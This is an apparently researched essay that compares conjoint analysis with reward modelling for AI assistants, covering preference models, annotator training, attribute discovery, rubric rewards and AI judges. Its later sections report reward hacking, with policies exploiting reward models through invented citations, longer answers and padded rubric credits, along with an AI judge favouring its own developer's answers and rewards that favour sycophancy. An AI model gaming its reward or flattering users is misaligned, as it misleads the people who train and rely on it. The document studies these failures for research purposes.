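Researchers knew early on that people violate the axioms behind additive measurement. Huber recalled at the 2004 conference that human respondents consistently failed tests of these axioms, but practitioners kept using the method because its market simulations were valuable. He attributed the simulations' success to people simplifying their choices in a survey much as they do in a shop. If a buyer looks only at brand and price in both places, part-worths fitted to the survey will predict what the buyer chooses in the shop, even if the buyer doesn't decide by adding up utilities.

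This defence fails when people simplify differently in a survey than in a shop. A survey that shows four attributes can make all of them matter, while a buyer in a shop may never look at two of them. The defence also fails when real decisions involve hurdles that no trade-off can overcome. At the same conference, Vickers, Mellor and Brice reported that conjoint forecasts for new drugs were often two to three times higher than market knowledge suggested. Their remedy included a cut-off for each physician, to reflect reluctance to prescribe anything new. They also adjusted for limits set by insurers, so the additive model was not the only cause of the excess.

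Good predictions also don't prove that the part-worths describe how people decide. For the strict reader of cited answers in the example, a part-worth of 2 predicts most ordinary choices correctly but is badly wrong about the discount. The additive model is safest for options that resemble those in the survey, but companies often commission a study because they are planning something unlike those options.

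### What pairs can't reveal about similarity

A reward model trained with the two-option logit formula has the red bus problem by construction. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that ordinary comparison data isn't enough to learn a model with correlated utilities, which would be the obvious remedy.

To see why, take three answers, A, B and C, that are equally popular on average and whose utilities vary equally between people. Every pair then splits 50 to 50, however closely the utilities of A and B are related. The relationship shows only when people choose from all three. If C is unrelated to the others and r is the correlation between A and B, a probit model gives

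P(C is picked from all three) = 1/4 + arcsin((1 + r)/2) / 2π

| Correlation between A and B | Votes in every pair | C's share of choices from all three |
|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 50 to 50 | 27% |
| 0 | 50 to 50 | 33% |
| 0.8 | 50 to 50 | 43% |
| 1 | 50 to 50 | 50% |

In the last row, A and B are the red and blue buses. In the first row, people who like A tend to dislike B, so almost everyone likes at least one of the two, and C does badly.

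The theorem also applies when there are no ties. For any probit model with three or more options, infinitely many other combinations of averages and correlations predict the same votes in every pair. Choices of the best of three options do determine the averages and correlations, apart from the usual arbitrary zero and unit. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues also give a method that needs data roughly in proportion to the square of the number of options. They show that no method can do much better, because every pair has to appear together often enough, and 100 options make 4,950 pairs.

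The result applies to comparisons with no record of who made them. If one person with stable preferences judges A against B, B against C and A against C, the three votes rank the options and give the same information as choices among three options. So a developer could keep showing two options at a time and collect several related pairs from each annotator.

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues tested how much correlations help in predicting preferences. Each model used a person's ranking of four options to predict that person's preference between two others. In simulated data where all options were equally popular but strongly correlated, a plain logit and a probit trained on pairs both scored 50 percent, the same as guessing. A probit trained on choices among three options scored 79 percent.

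The gain almost vanished on real ratings and rankings of jokes, films and sushi. Across 16 versions of these datasets, the probit trained on sets of three beat the same probit trained on pairs by one to five percentage points. But it tied with the plain logit in 14 versions, beat it by two points in one and lost by one point in the other. The researchers explain that some options are simply more popular than others, which a logit captures well.

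Correlations were more useful for choosing a menu. Under every model, the best single sushi to offer was fatty tuna. For a menu of two, the best addition under the logit was ordinary tuna, which appeals to much the same people. Under the probit trained on threes, the best pair was ordinary tuna and sea urchin, because people who dislike tuna often love sea urchin. More people in the test group found their favourite on menus chosen using correlations. Similarly, when an assistant shows a user two drafts, the second adds little if it will please only those who already liked the first.

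### Preferences without a single score

Sometimes no single score per answer can fit even the votes on pairs. Suppose a third of users rank three answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one. Any scores that put A above B and B above C must also put A above C, so they can't match all three majorities. The best-fitting logit gives all three answers the same score and predicts 50 percent for every pair.

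A *general preference model* takes two answers and returns the probability that people prefer the first, without scoring either answer separately. The simplest version is a network that reads both answers together. Another version gives each answer a position in space. Place A, B and C on a circle at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and let

P(first over second) = σ(0.8 × sin(second angle − first angle))

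where σ is the two-option logit formula. The sine is 0.87 for A over B, for B over C and for C over A, so the model predicts 67 percent each time and reproduces the votes. Yifan Zhang and co-authors (2024) proposed a model of this type with many more dimensions, in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, and reported higher accuracy than an ordinary reward model on RewardBench.

This flexibility makes it harder to choose the best answer. With 40 answers, a reward model needs 40 scores, while a general preference model may need up to 780 comparisons and still find no overall winner. Developers then need a method that works without scores, such as Nash learning. Cycles can arise even when everyone's preferences are rational, as in the example, where every user has a consistent ranking. Uneven attention can also produce cycles, and a general preference model would then reproduce the annotators' oversights.

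### Changing the people instead of the model

If people's answers don't fit the assumed model, researchers can also try to change the answers. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tried this with a simple computer game. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a policy on a learned reward.) A player drives a delivery van across a grid, losing a point or two for most moves and gaining 1 point for a coin and 50 for reaching the destination. A player who hits a sheep loses 50 points, and the game ends. Participants learned these rules, then compared pairs of short drives, mostly three moves long.

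Researchers disagree about how people make such comparisons. Most reward-learning methods assume that people prefer the drive with the higher *score so far*. Others assume that people look ahead and prefer the drive with the higher *best possible final score*, the total if the van drove perfectly from then on. Suppose one drive picks up a coin but ends seven moves from the destination, and the other gets no coin but ends three moves away. The first has the higher score so far (−2 against −3), but the second has the higher best possible final score (44 against 41). An algorithm that assumes the wrong rule will misinterpret the choice.

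The researchers tried to steer people towards each rule in three ways. They displayed the relevant figure beside each drive, taught people to calculate and use it, or reworded the question. In the wording experiment, the control group was asked "Which path do you prefer?", while the others were asked either which path had better immediate outcomes or which reflected better decision-making. The table shows how often people's answers agreed with the rule.

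| What changed | Rule | Control group | After the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure displayed | Score so far | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Figure displayed | Best possible final score | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Score so far | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | Best possible final score | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a different game | Score so far | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Training, then a different game | Best possible final score | 72.9% | 72.6% |
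| Question | Score so far | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Question | Best possible final score | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Displaying the scores and training both worked, but only training is practical, because nobody can display scores from a reward function they are still trying to learn. Rewording the question helped with one rule but not the other. In a version of the game with random tunnels, agreement differed by +1.6 and −4.7 points in two other comparisons of wording, and neither difference was statistically reliable.

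Apart from those in the first experiment, these figures come from only nine or ten people per group, though each person judged about 50 pairs. The statistical tests treat every answer as independent evidence, which makes the results look more certain than they are. In the main training experiment, comprehension and attention checks removed 19 of the 49 people, including nearly half of the control group and nearly half of the group taught the score so far, but only one of the 11 people taught the other rule. The remaining groups may therefore have differed in more than their training.

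Groups whose answers fitted the assumed rule better usually yielded better rewards, in that policies trained on those rewards played the game nearly perfectly more often. The clearest exception was the group trained on the score so far, whose answers fitted the rule well but whose learned rewards often produced poor play. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the choice of pairs. Adding a constant to the reward for every move doesn't affect a comparison between drives with the same number of moves, but it can determine whether the van should finish quickly or keep driving. The rewards improved when the researchers added 50 artificial comparisons in which one drive reached the destination early.

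#### Better measurement or a rule imposed on people?

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they are trying to change only how people turn their values into answers, not the values themselves. There is a reasonable case for this, because the question "Which path do you prefer?" is ambiguous. If a surveyor asks how big a house is, some people will give the floor area and others the number of rooms. A more precise question improves the data without changing anyone's house. Conjoint analysts also shape the task, by choosing which attributes respondents see and giving them practice questions.

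But the trained participants were asked a question with a correct answer, either which path had the highest score so far or which had the highest possible final score, so they were no longer stating a preference in the ordinary sense. When the researchers asked how often they agreed with the rule they had been taught, on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), the average was 6.3 for the best possible final score and only 4.2 for the score so far. In the experiment with a second game, people followed the score-so-far rule 86 percent of the time but rated their agreement with it at 4.8. People can evidently apply a rule consistently without thinking it identifies the better option.

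That did no harm in the game, because the researchers had supplied the values the algorithm was supposed to recover. It would matter more for annotators judging advice about a family conflict. If a developer taught them that the better answer always has more practical steps, their votes would become more consistent and the reward model would become more accurate on held-out pairs, but that accuracy would partly measure how well the annotators had learned the developer's rule.

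The experiments suggest a way to tell whether teaching people a rule only clarifies the question or changes what they report. Researchers could teach different rules to two groups with similar values, then fit each group's answers with the rule it learned. If the training only clarifies the question, both datasets should lead to roughly the same reward, provided the pairs are varied enough to determine it. If the rewards differ, at least one of the rules has changed what people report. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues couldn't run this test on people's own values, since everyone in the study had learned the same point system. They do propose collecting answers under several rules, but because each rule can supply information the others lack. For example, people judging outcomes would say that winning a lottery is better than losing it, while people judging decisions would say that buying the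 ticket was a mistake either way.

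## Where do reward models differ from conjoint studies?

Developers of reward models use the same formula as conjoint analysts, but in different circumstances. They don't choose the attributes in advance, and they train an assistant to get high scores from the model. They often ask annotators to judge on someone else's behalf, and they increasingly get the judgements from AI models. Each of these differences makes some conjoint findings less applicable to reward models.

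### Finding the attributes in free text

A conjoint analyst who wants to know how much people value citations includes them as an attribute on the cards that respondents compare. A reward model developer with thousands of judged answers has no list of attributes and has to work out afterwards which features the annotators responded to.

One way to identify the likely reasons for people's choices is to ask a language model. In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) took 18,319 votes from Chatbot Arena, told GPT-4o which answer had won each vote, and asked it for the likely reasons. GPT-4o produced 4,469 different descriptions and grouped them into 230 categories. The researchers kept the 21 categories that applied to at least 1 percent of the votes. Clarity came up in 48 percent of votes, thoroughness in 39 percent, accuracy in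 29 percent and conciseness in 15 percent.

Vodrahalli and colleagues report that the 21 categories capture more than 89 percent of the variation in preferences, but this figure is the share of GPT-4o's descriptions that the categories cover, not the share of votes they could predict. GPT-4o had been given the winner when it wrote the descriptions, so it could call a long winner thorough and a short winner concise, and reasons like these can fit every vote even if they couldn't have predicted any. The researchers also asked 50 people to pick reasons from a list. These people chose GPT-4o's reason more than 70 percent of the time, but they too knew which answer had won.

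To find out how much the attributes explain, researchers have to predict votes from them. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) does this for seven datasets. The researchers converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one answer's list from the other's. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each difference using a few features from a fixed set, in this case about four out of 32. A language model described each feature in words, such as "uses emojis", and the researchers fitted a logit to predict the votes from the features.

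These features reached an average AUC of 0.672, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction. An ordinary reward model reached 0.766, so the features account for about two thirds of what a reward model learns beyond guessing. The researchers had removed questions with a correct answer, such as mathematics problems, so the result covers only matters of taste and judgement. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, 2025) presents an earlier method that compresses preference data into written principles. Movva and colleagues compared the two methods and found fewer statistically reliable preferences with the earlier one.

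Some of what a reward model learns may be hard to put into words. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, tried to predict the choices of AI judges. When they extracted 32 features with a sparse autoencoder that had no access to the choices, they could describe 18 reliably, and the AUC was 0.61 to 0.66. When they took the features from a network trained to predict the choices, the AUC rose to 0.81 to 0.84, but they could describe at most six. Using only features that people can describe may reduce accuracy less than these results suggest. *From Weights to Words* (2026) found that a preference model restricted to named features predicted new choices at least as well as one that used the same kind of data without names.

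Comparisons can also help to find the attributes themselves. Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026), in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, asked a language model to compare two texts at a time and name the differences. They analyzed its answers with a model related to the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the language model is more likely to mention a feature when the texts differ more on it. If the language model doesn't mention a feature, that is therefore evidence that the texts are similar on it. In a test with 200 invented cover letters, the method recovered all 16 features that the researchers had planted as targets. A model that read all the letters at once missed some features and merged others.

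#### What the pairs allow annotators to express

Votes carry information only about preferences for features that differ between the answers in a pair. Movva and colleagues call these a dataset's *measurable preferences*, and they depend on how developers generate the answers. In the PRISM dataset, where people from many countries rated answers from 21 models, the answers differ mostly in tone, style and willingness to answer. Another dataset, Community Alignment, has four answers from one model told to express diverse values, and these differ more in content, such as luxury or budget travel tips. So developers in effect choose which attributes people compare, often without knowing which ones they have chosen.

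A feature's weight can be hard to interpret even when the feature has a name. In Community Alignment, mentioning sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 percentage points, although three quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. The researchers read the examples and found that sustainability had little to do with the questions. A reward model trained on these votes might give lower scores to answers that mention sustainability even when it is relevant. Conjoint studies avoid this problem because every attribute on a card describes the product.

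Asking people which attributes matter also works less well with free text. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) uses PRISM because its 1,396 participants had said how much they cared about seven attributes, including factuality and safety, before rating answers from 1 to 100. Length wasn't one of the seven, but among answers to the same prompt, an increase of one standard deviation in length went with a rating 5.6 points higher. A similar increase in refusal language went with a rating 2.1 points lower.

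People who said they cared more about an attribute didn't, on average, give more weight to the researchers' text measure of it, such as a count of cautionary phrases for safety. But they gave higher ratings to models that other participants saw as strong on that attribute, so their statements reflected real preferences that the text measures missed. Written requests were more useful for concrete features. People who asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave less weight to length later.

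The conjoint finding that direct questions often predict choices well is weaker for reward models, because "safe" can be a level that everyone reads the same way on a conjoint card, while each reader has to judge whether a model's answer is safe. Personal information also added very little to predictions in PRISM. The best model that used it raised accuracy on new choices by 0.13 percentage points, compared with 1.11 points for a better model of everyone's pooled ratings. Most participants had only about six conversations, so this doesn't show that personalisation would fail with more data.

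### Putting the attributes back

A developer can also write a list of attributes, called a *rubric*, and build the reward from it. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) worked with Claude to turn Anthropic's published constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave, into 329 items, such as overstating certainty or giving overly harsh feedback. An AI judge scores an answer on each item, and the reward is a weighted sum of the scores. The researchers fitted the weights to AI rankings of answers, using 89 items that either varied enough or were needed for the experiments.

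These weights are effectively part-worths, and developers can change them. The researchers raised the weight on conservative arguments and lowered the weight on liberal ones by the same amount, then trained models on the answers with the highest rewards. The models became more conservative, even on topics left out of training, while their harmfulness changed little. Helpfulness and harmfulness were harder to separate, because a higher weight on fulfilling requests increased both. The fitted weights also rewarded sycophancy, which the researchers corrected by penalising it.

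A rubric therefore lets the analyst look up a weight again, but the scores on its items are still judgements. A conjoint respondent is told whether a car has four doors, whereas an AI judge can be wrong about whether an answer is overconfident. Rubrics can also be poor. *C2* (2026) reports that a reward model became less accurate when it wrote its own rubrics, so the researchers trained models on both helpful and misleading rubrics to make them more selective.

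Another way to make a reward readable is to build the sparse autoencoder into the reward model, as in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025). A four-billion-parameter model of this type scored 73.8 percent on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench. The best model at the time scored 84.1 percent on RewardBench 2.

### Searching for the highest score

A market simulator usually just predicts choices, while policy training searches for the text that gets the highest reward. An answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, so this search also finds the reward model's mistakes.

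Suppose a reward model is right about everything except invented citations, which it takes for real ones and scores above all other answers. One answer in 100 contains them. Only 2 percent of random holdout pairs include such an answer, so the flaw can lower accuracy by at most 2 points. Now a developer samples several answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, a method called *best-of-N*:

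| Answers sampled | Chance that the chosen answer has invented citations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 4 | 4% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 500 | 99% |

Holdout accuracy weights a mistake by how common it was before the search, but the search makes it common. Policy training can go further and produce answers unlike any that annotators have compared. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that the reward for such answers is an extrapolation. The book also warns that if every rejected answer in the data is obviously bad, the reward model may learn about format or refusals without learning to recognise subtle falsehoods.

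A conjoint analyst's product search carries less of this risk, because it uses only levels from the survey and a manager can spot an unrealistic plan. So the success of additive models with familiar options gives little reason to trust a reward model after a long search.

#### Does accuracy predict the results of training?

Researchers have studied this problem, known as over-optimisation, for several years. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) uses the term "proxy gap" for the difference between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy it produces, and cites work on it from 2023 and 2024. More recent studies suggest that accuracy predicts policy quality well for best-of-N but less reliably for reinforcement learning.

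*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 100 reward models on 1,865 prompts, most of them new questions from real users. For most prompts, a model had to pick the one correct answer out of four. A model's accuracy on this test correlated strongly with how well it worked in best-of-N sampling. Accuracy also helped in reinforcement learning, but the most accurate model wasn't always the best choice, and results could be much worse if the reward model and the policy came from different families of language models. A conjoint study's hit rate doesn't depend in this way on who uses the estimates.

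*R-Align* (2026) trained the same eight-billion-parameter policy separately with two reward models that had similar scores on three benchmarks. The reward rose steadily in both runs. One policy kept improving on tests of general ability, science, code and instruction following, while the other's average score collapsed. This shows that similar accuracy doesn't guarantee similar results, though two reward models are too few to estimate how often this happens.

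*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) likewise found that reward models with higher RewardBench scores were better overall, but that vulnerability to exploitation mattered more for training. The policy tended to raise its reward by writing longer answers when the reward model had 7 billion parameters, while answer lengths were much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter model.

Readable attributes don't prevent exploitation either. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model on medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. An AI grader decided which criteria each answer met. Every 25 training steps, the researchers counted how many of the model's newly credited criteria had that credit unanimously rejected by three stronger AI judges.

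| Grader used in training | Agreement with the panel before training | Rejected credits, medicine | Rejected credits, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 76–83% | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92% | 15–21% throughout | 19–28% throughout |

With the weaker grader, the reward kept rising while the panel's scores levelled off. The grader often credited answers that met only part of a criterion or implied something without stating it. On a separate medical benchmark, the policy's performance peaked at step 200 and then fell by a quarter of its gain.

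The stronger grader reduced these errors, but the trained policy still wasn't clearly better than the untrained model. AI judges who used the rubrics preferred the trained policy's answers, while judges without the rubrics preferred the untrained model's. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. The rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including particular content, so the policy could increase its reward by adding claims. Leaving an attribute out of a conjoint study makes its forecasts less accurate, but leaving one out of a reward can also make the policy's answers worse on that attribute, because training doesn't penalize the decline.

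All the judges in this experiment were AI models, although the panel agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another. In practice, the reward needs continued testing on the policy's latest answers. Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that takes less work to check. They compared the probability the policy assigned to its own rubric-guided answers with and without the rubric in view. This measure peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's scores, whereas the reward was not a useful warning sign with the weaker grader.

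### Judging for other people

A conjoint respondent usually says which car they would like to own, while an annotator may be told to choose the answer that would best serve someone else. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* stresses that preference labels are judgements made under instructions, time pressure and possible ambiguity, unlike the correct answers in a mathematics dataset.

Suppose the guidelines favour answers that recommend a tax adviser for complicated returns. An annotator who finds such advice tiresome may still choose it. The "true preference" could then mean what the annotator likes, what the user would want, or what a correct reading of the guidelines implies. The logit formula fits votes of any of these kinds, so the developer can't tell from the fit which one was measured.

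Conjoint methods for handling differences between people then need a different interpretation. Two buyers who disagree about colour can both be right, and a latent class model can help a company serve them both. But when two annotators disagree about a guideline, one may have misread it, and fitting separate weights for each annotator would preserve the mistake. Incentives also work differently, because giving annotators the answer they chose would encourage them to follow their own tastes when the developer wants them to think of the user.

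Voters on Chatbot Arena express their own preferences, but developers don't always want to follow those preferences. Movva and colleagues found that refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In many of these pairs, one answer correctly refused a toxic request and the other complied. A small reward model trained on the votes was right on only 8.9 percent of the safety questions in RewardBench 2, where guessing would get 25 percent. When the researchers reversed the 1,000 votes that most strongly showed this preference against refusals, safety accuracy rose to 46.2 percent, with no clear loss on other subjects.

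Reversing 1,000 answers would be falsification in a conjoint study. It was a sensible correction here only if the votes are meant to help build an assistant that meets some standard, rather than to find out what the voters want.

#### Are preferences the wrong target?

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI systems shouldn't aim to satisfy preferences at all. It criticises four common assumptions: that people roughly maximise a utility function, that rational agents must maximise expected utility, that an AI serves one person by satisfying that person's preferences, and that it serves many people by satisfying their combined preferences.

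They argue in part that a utility function puts everything on one scale, while someone may have no settled rate for trading honesty against kindness. People also construct many preferences when asked, for reasons that a recorded choice leaves out. If those reasons change with the situation, an assistant that learned only the choice can't detect when it no longer applies.

The other part is which preferences should count. Utility theory requires preferences to be consistent but not acceptable, so a consistent wish to harm someone meets its requirements. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, adds that people may lack information or have adapted their wishes to poor circumstances. For example, someone who has never had good medical care may ask for very little of it.

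Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should instead meet the standards that fit its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people affected should agree on these standards. Li gives the example of a hospital, where nurses may put more weight on holistic care and physicians on accurate diagnosis. Averaging their preferences would blur this difference, but both professions accept principles such as respect for patients' autonomy, which could guide an AI system used by either.

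The argument is strongest for general-purpose assistants. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward learning for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade one value for another. Most conjoint studies fit this description, since a buyer who pays $100 for a larger screen is trading money for screen size.

But a standard such as "be a good assistant" doesn't decide hard cases. To fill in the details, developers would still have to ask people about examples, and comparing two answers is a convenient way to ask. These people would also disagree, so developers would again face the problem of combining judgements. Li also acknowledges that communities with fewer resources may find it harder to take part in setting the standards.

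The most useful part of the criticism for reward modelling may therefore be Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' narrower objection that developers confuse judgements about a particular norm with what people prefer all things considered. A developer could keep the comparisons and the logit formula, but ask annotators which answer better meets a stated standard and treat the reward as a measure of that standard. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* makes the related point that direct preference optimisation removes the separate reward model but doesn't supply a theory of whose preferences count.

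### Answers from AI models

Many preference labels now come from language models, which are cheaper and faster than people. In Gaebler and colleagues' experiments, the model being trained scored the rubric items and ranked the answers. The fitted weights therefore describe that model's interpretation of the constitution rather than any human annotator's preferences.

Wedgwood and colleagues compared AI and human judgements on 27,734 pairs of answers to questions without a single correct answer. The judgements of GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash matched people's about 70 percent of the time. That may be better than it looks, because people also disagree with each other. If people split 75 to 25 on every pair, two people chosen at random would agree only 62.5 percent of the time, and a judge who always sided with the majority would agree with a random person 75 percent of the time.

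Agreement was much worse on academic and legal advice from Reddit, where GPT-5.1 matched users' votes only about 30 percent of the time, well below the 50 percent expected from guessing. GPT-5.1 favoured longer, more formal academic advice. Users liked legal answers that pointed to outside resources, but GPT-5.1 marked them down. Reddit votes aren't careful comparisons, so not all of the difference is the model's mistake. Still, a developer who had tested the judge only on general questions wouldn't have expected so much disagreement.

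An AI judge also applies the same biases to every pair it labels. GPT-5.1 chose answers from OpenAI's models 12 percentage points more often than people did. Collecting more labels from it wouldn't average this bias out, and asking it the same questions again wouldn't expose the bias, because a judge can be consistently wrong.

#### Simulated survey respondents

Market researchers have a similar reason to use language models, because a single conjoint study can take hundreds of respondents and several weeks. *Agentic Economic Modeling* (2025) proposes surveying about 10 percent of the usual number of people and simulating the rest with language models tuned on real choices between shops with different delivery options. *Your Reviews Replicate You* (2026) builds "digital twins" of customers from their reviews. Wang (2025), in *Simulating and Analysing Human Survey Responses with Large Language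 Models*, tested several models on household energy choices and found that large cloud-based models didn't consistently beat smaller ones run locally.

Wang, Zhang and Zhang warned in *Large Language Models for Market Research* (2024) that replacing people entirely with simulated answers can bias the estimates. Adding simulated answers to real ones doesn't remove the bias by itself. Suppose people's answers give citations a part-worth of 1.0, simulated answers give 0.6, and there are ten times as many simulated answers. Pooling them gives about 0.64. The standard error is smaller than with people's answers alone, so the analyst becomes more confident in a worse estimate. They propose a statistical method for combining the two sources that is meant to avoid this problem.

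Hung, Midha and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test so far in *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*. They used five language models to rerun six published political science studies, covering 13 experimental set-ups. They gave each simulated respondent a real respondent's demographic profile and, where the records allowed, the same options that person saw.

The models often matched how frequently people chose profiles with a given level, and sometimes whether an attribute helped or hurt. They did poorly on the size of effects, differences between subgroups and the choices of individuals, and the results varied from one model to another. The original studies were already published, so some findings may have been in the models' training data, which would make the simulations look better than they are. But the researchers chose inexpensive models such as GPT-4o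 and Llama 3.3 rather than the most advanced ones, so current models might do better.

These weaknesses matter more for reward models than for many surveys. A company that wants to know which colour is most popular needs only accurate overall shares. But a reward model learns from individual choices, and policy training depends on the size of the gaps between rewards. The simulated respondents got both the individual choices and the size of the gaps wrong.

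Sometimes the aim is to apply written guidelines rather than imitate people. An AI judge might do this more faithfully than a tired annotator. Disagreeing with ordinary users wouldn't count against it, so the developer would have to test it against careful applications of the guidelines. Limiting the reward to named attributes can also reduce the damage from bad labels. When Gaebler and colleagues used preference labels with a deliberate gender bias, standard reward models largely reproduced the bias, while rubric-based rewards passed on much less of it.
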